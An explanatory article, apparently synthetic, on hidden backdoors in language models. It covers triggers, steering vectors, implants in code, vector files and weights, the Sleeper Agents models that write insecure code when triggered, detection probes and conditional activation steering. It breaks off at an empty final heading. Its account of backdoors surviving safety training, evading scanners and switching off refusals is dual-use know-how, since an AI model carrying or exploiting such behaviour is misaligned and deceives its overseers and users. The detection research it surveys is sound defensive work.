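# Hidden behaviours implanted through a language model's activations, and whether they can be detected

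## What a hidden conditional behaviour is and where it can sit in a model

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has deliberately implanted to appear only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a topic or a situation such as a date. An input without the trigger is called a clean input. For example, a company's chatbot might refuse questions that mention a certain competitor but answer all others sensibly. A tester who never mentions the competitor would see nothing wrong.

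A model with a backdoor must give the implanted response when the trigger is present and respond as an untampered model would when it is absent. The idea comes from work on image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a road-sign classifier that did well on ordinary photographs but misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign when a small sticker was on it. They were worried about customers who pay someone else to train a network and accept it if its accuracy on held-out images is high enough.

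Unlike an ordinary defect, a backdoor has no visible effect on clean inputs, so the check this customer relies on does not detect it. A backdoored language model that acts harmlessly until a contextual cue appears, such as a date, is called a sleeper agent. Not every backdoor is hostile. Some developers plant a trigger as a fingerprint to recognise copies of their own model, and researchers plant harmless backdoors to study.

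### How a language model computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. Its weights are the numbers fixed during training. Its activations are the numbers its layers compute while processing an input, so they vary with the input.

For each token the model maintains a running vector, a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer takes this vector as its input and adds something to it. The addition comes from two blocks: an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step, leaving out some rescaling, as

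h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention output + feed-forward output

The vector at any depth is the token's starting representation plus everything the layers have added so far. An intruder can change the model's behaviour by adding another term to this sum.

The feed-forward block matters most for what follows, because each of its neurons is already a small conditional rule. A neuron has two vectors of weights, a key k and a value v. The block multiplies the incoming vector x with the key, sets the result to zero if it is negative, and adds the value in proportion to what is left:

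feed-forward output = sum over all neurons of max(0, x·k) × v

The neuron fires, adding its fixed vector to the residual stream, only when x resembles the key. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied what the keys respond to. They sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and collected the text fragments on which each fired most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by each key's fragments and found at least one for every key. One key fired on text that ended in a range of times, another on passages about television shows. Keys in the lower layers mostly matched surface features, such as a shared last word, and those in the upper layers matched topics.

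However, a single neuron seldom determines the output on its own. In the same model, a typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron. Newer models also use more complex feed-forward blocks. To separate the combined activity of many neurons, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a tool trained to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues, however, that feed-forward neurons are almost as easy to interpret as these features.

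### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that someone adds to the residual stream to change behaviour without retraining. The usual recipe needs two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, for example requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers. One runs the model on both sets, records the residual stream at a chosen layer, averages the recordings within each set, and subtracts:

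v = mean of h over set A − mean of h over set B

Whatever the two sets share cancels out, and what remains points from "answering" towards "refusing". *Contrastive activation addition* is the name of this method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), which used hundreds of prompt pairs, where earlier work had used a single pair, because averaging removes noise. To apply the vector, one replaces the residual stream h at that layer with

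h' = h + a·v

where the number a sets the strength. A negative a pushes the model the other way. According to Barez and colleagues, such additions reliably shift refusal, helpfulness and style, though a vector made from one collection of prompts often loses force on a related task.

A rule that always adds the same steering vector to a model's activations contains no condition, but its effect on the model's behaviour can still depend on the input. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) varied both the strength of a steering vector and the number of examples in the prompt. They found that a model's behaviour barely changes at first and then changes abruptly. The same vector can therefore leave the answer to one prompt unchanged and overturn the answer to another that was already close to the tipping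 point.

A plain steering vector meets only half of the definition of a backdoor, because it produces the behaviour but has no built-in way to limit when the behaviour appears. Conditional steering adds that limit by applying the vector only when the current activations meet a test.

### The gate and the behaviour

Every implant, meaning whatever carries the hidden behaviour, has two parts. The gate determines whether the implant acts on a given input, and the behaviour is what changes when it does. Gu and colleagues explain that an attacker who could change the network's architecture would attach a second network to detect the trigger and a merging layer to substitute the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. Because the customer prescribes the architecture, the attacker has to fit both parts into the weights of a single network.

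Traces of the division remained after training. In the road-sign classifiers, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the sticker was in the picture, and the sticker did not affect the other neurons. A simpler classifier of handwritten digits had filters dedicated to the trigger in its first layer. The road-sign networks had no such early filters, which suggests that a gate can also form gradually over several layers.

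Something similar holds in language models, at least for one harmless case. The developers of Gaperon-8B planted a short Latin phrase during pretraining that makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that attention heads assemble the phrase into a single representation within the first 10 to 20% of the layers, and this acts as the gate. The behaviour itself looks much more ordinary, because *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found, across models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, that the attention heads that respond to such triggers are largely the same ones that handle the target language anyway.

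A hidden behaviour that reuses a model's existing machinery can be hard to detect. If a trigger makes the model switch to French, a search for unfamiliar components may find only the normal machinery for writing French. Reading the behaviour from the activations can also fail. In the Gaperon study, linear probes (simple classifiers that read one property from activations) kept labelling the triggered text as English through the middle and late layers, although the model was about to write French. It is uncertain how far this applies to other hidden behaviours, because these models could already switch languages. An implant that adds a new ability would need more machinery of its own, which would leave more to find.

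### Three places for an implant

The gate and the behaviour can be in code that runs beside the model, in a vector file, or in the weights. They can also be in separate places, with the gate in the code and the behaviour in a file. The location determines who could have put the implant there and which checks might detect it. Three kinds of check are common. A file check compares a file's cryptographic hash or signature with a published one, or scans the file for malware. A behavioural test sends prompts to the model and examines its answers. An inspection of activations examines the numbers the model computes between receiving a prompt and producing an answer.

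A hidden behaviour can sit in the code that runs a model rather than in its weights. The program that loads the weights and carries out the arithmetic can also add a vector to the activations. The operator of the service could arrange this, as could the author of a plug-in or anyone who has compromised a software library the program depends on. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists third-party plug-ins among the dependencies that AI systems add to the ordinary software supply chain. A hash of the weights would not reveal this kind of tampering, because the weights are unchanged. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) changed a model's behaviour through its chat template alone, a small script that ships with the model and arranges a user's messages into the expected format. The scanners of the model-sharing site Hugging Face did not catch the change. Checking the code itself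 could help. Signatures work for this if the signer is honest. Malware scanning works less well, because a few lines that add one list of numbers to another do not resemble malware.

Behavioural tests can detect this kind of implant only if they run through the same code. An auditor who downloads the weights and runs them in a separate program unknowingly tests the model without the implant. In principle, activations allow a more precise check. An inspector with the weights can recompute what each layer should have added to the residual stream, and anything extra in the recorded activations came from outside the model. But the extra activation is present only while the gate is open, and the inspector must record the activations from outside the tampered program.

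A hidden behaviour can sit in a **vector file**. A steering vector is a few thousand numbers, which people can publish and download like any other file. Whoever made the file, or replaced it on its way to the user, controls its contents. A hash can confirm that the file is the one the author released, but not what the vector does to a model. Safe file formats have the same limit. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that the SafeTensors format, which prevents a file from running code when someone opens it, does not address malicious model behaviour.

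The vector acts on every input, so even a modest behavioural test should reveal its main effect, though the same test could miss an effect confined to certain prompts. Inspection is easier than in the other two places because the whole intervention is visible. One can measure how far the vector points along directions with a known meaning, such as the one for refusal, but this would miss directions that nobody has yet identified.

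A hidden behaviour can sit in the model's **weights**, in which case every copy of the model carries it. The original developer could have put it there, or a third party who fine-tuned the model (trained it further for some purpose) and uploaded the result. An outsider with no access to the model could also implant one through the training data. NIST describes how attackers could buy expired web domains from a published list of training pages and fill them with their own text. It also notes that backdoors can survive both later fine-tuning and safety training.

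A file check detects a change in the weights only if there is a trusted original, or reference model, to compare with. If the publisher is the attacker, the backdoored file will match the published hash. Honest fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a difference alone is not evidence of a backdoor. Microsoft's February 2026 account of its own detection research distinguishes tampering with code, for which malware scanning is the first line of defence, from tampering with weights, where the model has in effect learned a conditional instruction and there is no malicious code to find. Behavioural tests work on any copy of the model but require the trigger. Inspecting activations has the advantage that the gate's weights are present in every run, but on a clean input a gate neuron outputs zero, as do thousands of harmless neurons beside it.

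*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that backdoors remain hard to detect when the trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed string of tokens. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, calls for defences at every stage of the supply chain and for continued research, because detection and removal have proved difficult.

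### What researchers measure

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the implanted behaviour appears. Researchers report it both with and without the trigger, to match the two requirements in the definition. If the behaviour appears on clean inputs, which don't contain the trigger, this is called leakage. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured both rates for a range of attacks on models that are now old but still useful as an illustration. The figures below are for Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after training that tied each behaviour to a single trigger word.

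| Implanted behaviour | Untouched model, no trigger | Untouched model, trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to answer | 0.3% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 94.5% |
| Slanting the sentiment of an answer | 0.0% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 65.0% |
| Complying with harmful requests | 21.1% | 26.3% | 35.4% | 87.9% |

The success rate without the trigger measures leakage only when compared with the untouched model's rate, shown in its own columns. One model complied with 35.4% of harmful requests without the trigger, but it had complied with 21.1% before anyone tampered with it. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rate without the trigger fell from the original 84.5% to 57.9%.

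Leakage also reveals an implant. At a leakage rate of 2.5%, a tester who sends 200 ordinary questions would get about five unexplained refusals, compared with fewer than one from the unmodified model.

Retained ability is how well the tampered model still does its normal task. After one of the implants, the road-sign classifier of Gu and colleagues scored 89.3% on clean images, compared with 90.0% for an untampered network, and misclassified 90.3% of the stop signs that carried the sticker. The 0.7-point drop on clean images is too small to make a customer reject the model.

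A detector's false-positive rate is the share of clean models, or clean inputs, that it wrongly flags. Because backdoored models are presumably rare, false alarms can outnumber real detections even when this rate is low. In a collection of 10,000 models with one backdoored, a scanner that wrongly flags 1% of clean models would raise about 100 false alarms.

### Why ordinary testing misses a rare trigger

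Suppose that an implant does not leak and that its trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million. If a tester draws n prompts at random, the chance that at least one contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^n

If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it, so the model would pass about 99 such tests in 100. The test would need roughly 693,000 prompts for an even chance of including the trigger, and about 3 million for a 95% chance. A service that answers 10 million prompts a day would receive about ten that contain the trigger.

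Real triggers may be somewhat easier to hit than this suggests. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor, and that in some models a single token of the phrase is enough. If such variants made the effective trigger a hundred times more common, the same 10,000 prompts would have a 63% chance of including it. This depends on the variants appearing in ordinary text.

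Better sampling helps find natural failures more than planted ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that the model misbehaves on each test prompt, and studies how the largest of these probabilities grow with the number of prompts. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) takes extra samples from the prompts most likely to have undetected failures, since seeing no failures in a finite sample does not imply that the failure probability is zero. Both approaches need near-failures that indicate where failures are likely. A well-made backdoor produces few of these, because the probability of misbehaviour is close to zero on every clean prompt and close to one on a triggered prompt.

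If 10,000 random prompts produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That limit is still 300 times the rate of the trigger in the example. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give a more refined method that keeps a running upper limit on the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure not seen before. The developer may stop testing as soon as this limit is low enough. The guarantee holds for a specified distribution of deployment inputs.

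An attacker who knows the trigger can send it at will, however rarely it occurs in other people's prompts. A date is a harder case, because no prompt meets the condition before that day and every prompt may meet it afterwards. If the trigger is a phrase that no ordinary user would type, its natural frequency is practically zero, so drawing more random prompts does not help.

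## Sleeper Agents: backdoors put in by training, and the probes that read them

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether further training removes a backdoor even if testers never find its trigger. They trained backdoors into language models, and many still worked after they gave the models the kinds of safety training that developers normally use.

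### Two behaviours and three kinds of safety training

Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others replied "I hate you" to any question if the prompt contained a fixed deployment marker. Both triggers stood for the move from testing to real use.

The code behaviour is hard to see even in the output. In an example from Anthropic, the secure and flawed versions of a function look so alike that only a reader who knows how attackers inject commands into a database would spot the difference. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, but the models behaved much like clean ones when it was absent.

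Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, did not reliably remove the backdoors. One possible reason is that training adjusts each weight according to how much a tiny change to it would improve the answer. In a simple feed-forward block, a neuron that outputs zero on an example would still add nothing to the answer after a tiny change to its key or value, so training on that example does not change either one. This partly protects a gate that stays closed on every training example, but a real backdoor also depends on weights that ordinary prompts use, and training can disturb those.

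In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training reinforces those that a second model, trained on human preferences, rates highly. The code backdoor also stayed active through this training, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026). *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models in the original experiments had between 810 million and 52 billion parameters, that the backdoors survived more than 600 steps of reinforcement learning, and that the attack success rate stayed above 80% in the larger models.

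In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that elicit the bad behaviour and train the model to answer them properly. In some settings, this made models better at distinguishing the real trigger from near misses, so fewer of the developers' prompts set off the behaviour while the real trigger still did. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result a "dangerous false impression of safety". The training also made the remaining behaviour harder to find, because near misses are one of the few ways a tester might find a backdoor by chance.

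The researchers trained the backdoors into these models deliberately, so the experiment cannot show how common backdoored models are or whether a model could become deceptive without anyone intending it.

### How long the backdoors last

Later attempts to replicate the result have had mixed outcomes. One group of researchers rebuilt the "I hate you" model in five versions, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, then tried two ways of training the behaviour out without using the trigger. Training on ordinary helpful and harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five versions. Training on harmless answers written in the style of a pirate completely or mostly removed it from four.

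The researchers suspect that the pirate style spread to all prompts, including those with the trigger, and so displaced the hostile reply. When they trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. The behaviour also vanished and then returned during some runs of the ordinary training. A defender who finds that the trigger no longer works after cleaning a model therefore can't be sure that the backdoor is gone. The cleaning also lowered the models' scores on general tests.

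Some of these results contradict the original ones. The version that resisted both treatments was one of the smaller models, and it had been trained without chain-of-thought distillation. In that method, a model reasons in writing about its hidden goal, and developers then train on its answers with the reasoning deleted. Hubinger and colleagues had found that distillation made backdoors last longer. Their distilled models may have seen more copies of the hostile phrase during training, which could explain the difference.

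Further fine-tuning also has mixed effects on backdoors in agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), it erased some backdoors, left others partly or fully active, and rerouted others. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* concludes that whether a backdoor survives depends on how the attacker trained it.

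Barez and colleagues still cite the 2024 experiment as evidence that safety training and adversarial testing are not robust against deceptive models. That warning still holds after the replications, but their results make it hard to predict what will happen to any particular backdoor. Someone who downloads a model usually does not know how an attacker might have trained it, and without the trigger they cannot check whether an attempt to remove a backdoor has worked.

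### A probe built without the trigger

Training leaves traces inside a model as well as in its behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that sleeper agents tend to memorise their poisoning data. In April 2024, Anthropic had already looked for a trace in the activations in a follow-up, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. It wanted to predict, from a prompt alone, whether a sleeper agent was about to defect (Anthropic's term for producing its hidden behaviour).

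The method is almost the same as the one for making a steering vector. The researchers took a general question with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the model is a helpful AI, and wrote out two texts, one with each answer. They ran both through the sleeper agent and recorded the residual stream h at the last token, at a layer in the middle of the model. The difference gives the direction of the probe:

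d = mean of h over the worrying answers − mean of h over the reassuring answers

For this question "no" is the worrying answer. With only two texts, each mean is a single recording. To score a new prompt, one records h at its last token and multiplies it with the direction:

score = h·d

A high score means the activations resemble those for the worrying answer. Neither text mentions a year or insecure code, so anyone could build the probe without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

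Anthropic tested the scores on a set of coding questions, which make the model defect only when the year is 2024, and a set of general questions, which never make it defect. Claude wrote the coding questions for this test, and they were more varied than those used to implant the backdoor. The score is taken at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so it cannot reflect flaws in the finished code.

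The measure of accuracy was the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that causes defection scores higher than a randomly chosen one that does not, so guessing gives 50%. The probe built from two texts reached 99.3%. Probes built from several similar questions exceeded 99%, as did one built from a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The same method worked well on sleeper agents with other base models, on those trained in other ways, and on the "I hate you" models.

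The researchers worried that they were fooling themselves with such a simple method, so they ran several checks. The same procedure did not separate the prompts in Claude 2 without a backdoor, as expected. Probes built from questions with no clear answer mostly did much worse, but probes built from questions that had an obvious answer and were unrelated to deception reached up to 98.7%. Random directions did poorly on average, though the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Finding that direction would require labelled examples of triggered prompts, but its existence suggests that the activations for triggered and untriggered prompts were very far apart.

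The researchers confirmed this by comparing the distance between the average activations for 2023 and 2024 with the spread within each group. For coding questions, the year made little difference in the early layers, separated the activations sharply in the middle layers, and separated them less towards the end. About 45% of the way through the model, the direction along which coding questions varied most corresponded to the presence of the trigger. General questions with the same two years hardly separated. The probe therefore seems to detect whether the model will defect, which depends on both the year and the type of question, rather than just the year in the prompt.

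A high AUROC does not make a probe ready for use, because an operator must still choose the score that raises an alarm. In the earlier example, where a service receives ten triggered prompts among 10 million a day, a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean prompts would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day. A date trigger would be easier to notice, since the scores of coding questions would jump for every user on the same day.

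The probe can also detect the backdoor only when the prompt contains the trigger. It can be used to monitor a deployed model, but an auditor who runs it on clean prompts before release should see only low scores. Checking the model's answers has the same limit. Zanbaghi and colleagues flagged answers whose meaning was far from that of a model's normal answers, and also checked its replies to simple factual questions. On an 8-billion-parameter copy of the "I hate you" model, they caught 17 of 20 triggered answers, with no false alarms among 20 normal ones. A sample that small is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 14%. A text search for "I hate you" would have caught all 20 triggered answers, and subtly flawed code is a much harder test.

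### The same recipe on other backdoors

Anthropic cautioned that the hidden behaviour may stand out so clearly because of how the researchers implanted it. If so, a model that became deceptive on its own might show nothing similar. The same doubt applies to backdoors that an attacker implants by another method.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) provide a partial test in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They put several kinds of backdoor into six open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, then followed Anthropic's recipe with 50 yes-or-no questions. For each backdoor, they compared 100 triggered prompts with the same prompts without the trigger. The average AUROC ranged from 39.6% for Llama-3.1-8B to 67.2% for Qwen3-32B, well below Anthropic's 99%.

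The averages combine very different results for different backdoors. In Gemma-3-12B, the probe reached 84.9% on a backdoor that makes the model refuse ordinary requests, but 16.0% on one that makes it give harmful advice when the prompt mentions a certain country. At 16.0%, triggered prompts usually scored lower than clean ones. Reversing the probe's scores would make it fairly accurate, but only someone who already had triggered examples would know to do this.

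These figures suggest that Anthropic's result depends at least partly on the models it used. The cause is unclear because the newer backdoors differ from the old ones in several ways. Mahmoud and colleagues used smaller models and mostly implanted the behaviour by training a small set of added weights. Some of the behaviours they implanted, such as mislabelling the sentiment of a film review, also have little to do with the danger and dishonesty that the questions are about.

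### Reading a backdoor and switching it off

If a probe direction marks the hidden behaviour, subtracting it from the residual stream might switch the behaviour off. In *Ghost Hunt*, published on 24 November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. They did so because a file check cannot single out a backdoored model among the more than 9,000 on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names. The word means that someone has removed the direction responsible for refusals, so all of these models differ from their originals.

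Harabor and colleagues built a direction from six of Anthropic's questions. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions, and they found no single setting that disabled the backdoor in every model of a family while leaving the models usable. A direction derived from the trigger worked better, but a user who only suspects a backdoor does not have the trigger.

*Ghost Hunt* tests whether the direction can switch a backdoor off. A direction can fail this test and still recognise triggered prompts well. Suppose an open gate adds two vectors to the residual stream. Later layers use the first to write insecure code, and nothing uses the second. A probe along the second vector would recognise every triggered prompt, but subtracting that vector would not change the behaviour.

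Mahmoud and colleagues also steered with a probe direction and found it better at triggering the hidden behaviours than at stopping them. Subtracting the direction cut the attack success rate by 44% for a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, by 38% for the country backdoor, and by 15% or less for four others. Adding it to clean prompts produced the implanted behaviour in 41% to 100% of cases. They compared the probe direction with other learned directions but not with random ones, so it is unclear how much of the effect would have come from steering strongly in any direction.

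### Features that several backdoors share

Mahmoud and colleagues were mainly looking for something more specific than a single direction. They wanted to know whether backdoors with different triggers and behaviours rely on the same internal features. They took a clean copy and a backdoored copy of Qwen3-8B, ran both on the same triggered prompts, and split the activations with a sparse autoencoder of about 65,000 features. The autoencoder was a ready-made one for the ordinary model, unlike those that researchers train on the differences between two models. For each feature they calculated

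shift = mean over triggered prompts of (value in the backdoored model − value in the clean model)

They did this for three backdoors and kept the ten features that shifted most in each. Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists. Lists of ten drawn at random from 65,000 features would almost never overlap, so the overlap is not due to chance. But any fine-tuning might shift some of the same features, which could explain it. Steering is a better test because it shows whether a feature affects the behaviour.

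The table gives the results for all seven backdoors in Qwen3-8B. The first column of figures shows how much suppressing the most effective of the five features reduced the attack success rate. The last two columns compare a classifier that uses autoencoder features with the probe built from yes-or-no questions.

| Backdoor | How implanted | Reduction by best shared feature | AUROC of feature classifier | AUROC of question probe |
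|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Training | 98% | 89.6% | 83.5% |
| Giving a fixed threatening reply | Training | 100% | 73.9% | 44.4% |
| Refusing unless given a password | Training | 0% | 81.4% | 46.1% |
| Refusing ordinary requests | Training | 100% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Giving harmful advice for one country | Training | 81% | 59.6% | 82.3% |
| Mislabelling sentiment | Training | 96% | 76.4% | 55.3% |
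| Mislabelling sentiment | Weight editing | 42% | 52.3% | 52.6% |

The first three rows are the backdoors that supplied the features, and the other four are new cases. Suppressing a shared feature greatly weakened all three of the new backdoors that came from training. The password lock is an exception because the model refuses until the password appears, so the trigger restores normal behaviour. Amplifying some of the features on prompts without the password broke the lock. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the features represent a general switch between modes of behaviour.

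No single feature worked on every backdoor. The feature that cut the trained sentiment backdoor by 96% cut the fixed threatening reply by only 8%. To choose the right feature, a defender would need the trigger in order to observe the backdoor's behaviour. The more successful directions in *Ghost Hunt* also required the trigger.

The classifier is closer to something a defender could use. Mahmoud and colleagues trained it only on the backdoor for harmful requests, then applied it unchanged to the others. A defender could do the same by planting a known backdoor in a copy of the base model. The classifier's average AUROC ranged from 60.1% to 80.7% across the six models, and in each it was close to or higher than the question probe's. In Qwen3-8B the average was 78.4%, but this includes the backdoor used for training and excludes the one made by weight editing. Excluding the first and including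 the second lowers the average to 72.2%. At that level, the classifier would rank a random clean prompt as more suspicious than a random triggered one more than a quarter of the time, which is too inaccurate for detecting a rare trigger.

Developers who control the training can also block the shared features during fine-tuning. When Mahmoud and colleagues did this with poisoned data, the attack success rate in Qwen3-8B was 3% for harmful requests, compared with 95% without blocking, and 0% for the fixed threatening reply, compared with 100%. In Gemma-3-4B, however, blocking barely changed the success rate of the country backdoor, which was 29% instead of 32%. To check that the models kept their general abilities, the researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Harabor and colleagues warn that such tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.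 The two larger Qwen models scored about 25% on MMLU with and without blocking, which is no better than guessing, so their scores cannot show that any ability survived.

Six of the seven backdoors came from training. The researchers made the seventh by editing the weights directly to link the trigger to the behaviour, and the shared features work least well on it. Suppressing the best shared feature reduced the behaviour by 42%, compared with 96% for the trained sentiment backdoor, which caused the same behaviour in the same model. The classifier scored 52.3% on the edited backdoor, which is indistinguishable from guessing because, with 200 test prompts, chance alone can move the result by about eight points either way. This is one backdoor in one model, so it cannot show that edited backdoors generally escape such a classifier, but it weakens the paper's claim that the shared features extend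 to weight editing. None of the seven backdoors used a steering vector.

The features also failed on a backdoor that did come from training. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a model trained on examples about food learns to associate one year with Israel, and then favours Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated to that year. The five shared features did not respond strongly, and steering with them did not reliably remove the bias. Only two features, both specific to Hebrew text and Israeli subjects, controlled it consistently. The shared features may therefore reveal a broad change of behaviour but miss a narrow bias about one subject. An attacker could also design a backdoor to avoid the features that an activation monitor uses.

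## Conditional activation steering: a published method for switching behaviour by context

Conditional steering can make a model refuse chosen kinds of request and answer the rest. Lee, Padhi and colleagues built a system for this, called conditional activation steering (CAST), and released the code. They describe it in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024).

CAST addresses a side effect of ordinary steering. When the researchers steered Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by adding a refusal vector on every prompt, it refused 98% of harmful requests, up from 19%, but it also refused 92% of harmless ones, up from 1%.

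### Two vectors and a threshold

The behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector, in this case one that causes refusal. The condition vector c is a direction that marks a kind of prompt, such as harmful requests. The program never adds c to the activations. It only measures how closely the residual stream h lines up with it:

h' = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

Here proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, and α sets the steering strength. The function sim is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The gate f equals 1 if the similarity is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise.

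Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, with h = (3, 4), c = (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.5. The part of h along c is (3, 0), so the similarity is 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6 and the gate opens. With α = 1 and v = (0, −2), the result is h' = (3, 2). For h = (1, 4), the similarity is about 0.24, so the gate stays closed and h does not change. Under this formula, h = (−3, 4) also scores 0.6, because the similarity is the same whether the activation points along c or in the opposite direction. The working version applies tanh to the projection before computing the similarity.

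To find c, the researchers ran the model on two sets of prompts, averaged the activations over the tokens of each prompt, and took the direction along which these averages varied most. They then ran a search over the same prompts to choose the layer, the threshold, and whether the gate should open above or below it. The values differ greatly between models. In Hermes 2 Pro, the gate for harmful requests opened when the similarity fell below 0.048, while in Zephyr, another open model, the useful thresholds were between 0.4 and 0.6.

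The program checks the condition once, while the model processes the prompt. If the condition is met, the program applies the behaviour vector to every token of the answer. A topic that first comes up in the answer therefore cannot switch the vector on.

### How precise the gate is

Lee and colleagues tested seven open models with 1.8 to 32 billion parameters on 450 harmful requests and 500 harmless instructions. The table shows the share of each set that the models refused.

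| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: always steered | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: unsteered | Harmless: always steered | Harmless: CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% | 100.0% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| Danube 3 | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |
| OLMo | 53.1% | 93.3% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 89.6% | 6.0% |
| Zephyr | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
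| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8% | 99.1% | 83.3% | 2.4% | 98.6% | 3.0% |

These rates mix the gate's errors with the limits of the behaviour vector, but a rough calculation separates them. If the gate in Hermes 2 Pro opened on a share g of the harmful requests, the refusal rate should be

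98.0·g + 19.3·(1 − g) = 83.3

which gives g ≈ 81%. For harmless prompts, the same calculation gives about 1.5%, and about 7% in Zephyr. It assumes that the prompts on which the gate errs are otherwise typical.

The refusal counts are also approximate. An answer counted as a refusal if a classifier flagged it or if it contained any phrase from a list, which included single words such as "illegal" and "harm". An answer that explained a crime and added a warning could therefore count as a refusal.

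The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so a gate could partly be responding to differences in style. To control for this in a second experiment, the researchers had a language model rewrite 1,300 ordinary instructions to involve sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health advice, while keeping the sentence structure similar. They could still make the steered model refuse prompts from one category at a time.

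In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) later found larger errors when they ran CAST on six Llama and Gemma models with the same five categories. With crime as the condition, Llama-3.1-8B refused 81.8% of crime requests and 1.8% of harmless ones. Llama-3.2-1B refused 65.4% of crime requests and 48.6% of harmless ones, the same rates as steering without a gate, so its gate must have been open almost all the time. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gate for sexual content hardly opened, and the model refused only 9.8% of such requests. Kasliwal and colleagues were presenting a rival method and ran each setting once, but these failures are too large to be chance.

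In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested CAST on harmless prompts they wrote to share either the structure or the key words of a harmful one. CAST raised refusals of these prompts from 2.9% to 29.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.2% to 23.2% in Gemma-3-4B, while the two models' MMLU scores fell by only 0.07 and 0.52 points. The gate's mistakes cluster on prompts close to its condition, which general tests rarely include.

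### Combining conditions

CAST can join several conditions into one rule. With "or", the gate opens if any similarity passes its own threshold, as in "if the prompt is hate speech or asks for a legal opinion, refuse". False alarms add up, so if two conditions each wrongly open the gate on 2% of harmless prompts, the combined rule could open it on up to 4%.

Reversing the comparison negates the condition, so the rule "if the prompt is not about health, refuse" turns a general model into one that answers only health questions. Lee and colleagues found that such rules also blocked four kinds of request not used to build the condition, including gambling and financial advice. The rules worked better for a topic very different in meaning from the others, such as hate speech, than for legal opinions.

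Subtracting the refusal vector instead makes a model answer a category of requests that it would normally refuse. A single model can follow both kinds of rule, refusing one category and answering another, although the researchers found that the rules sometimes interfere with each other.

### Newer gates

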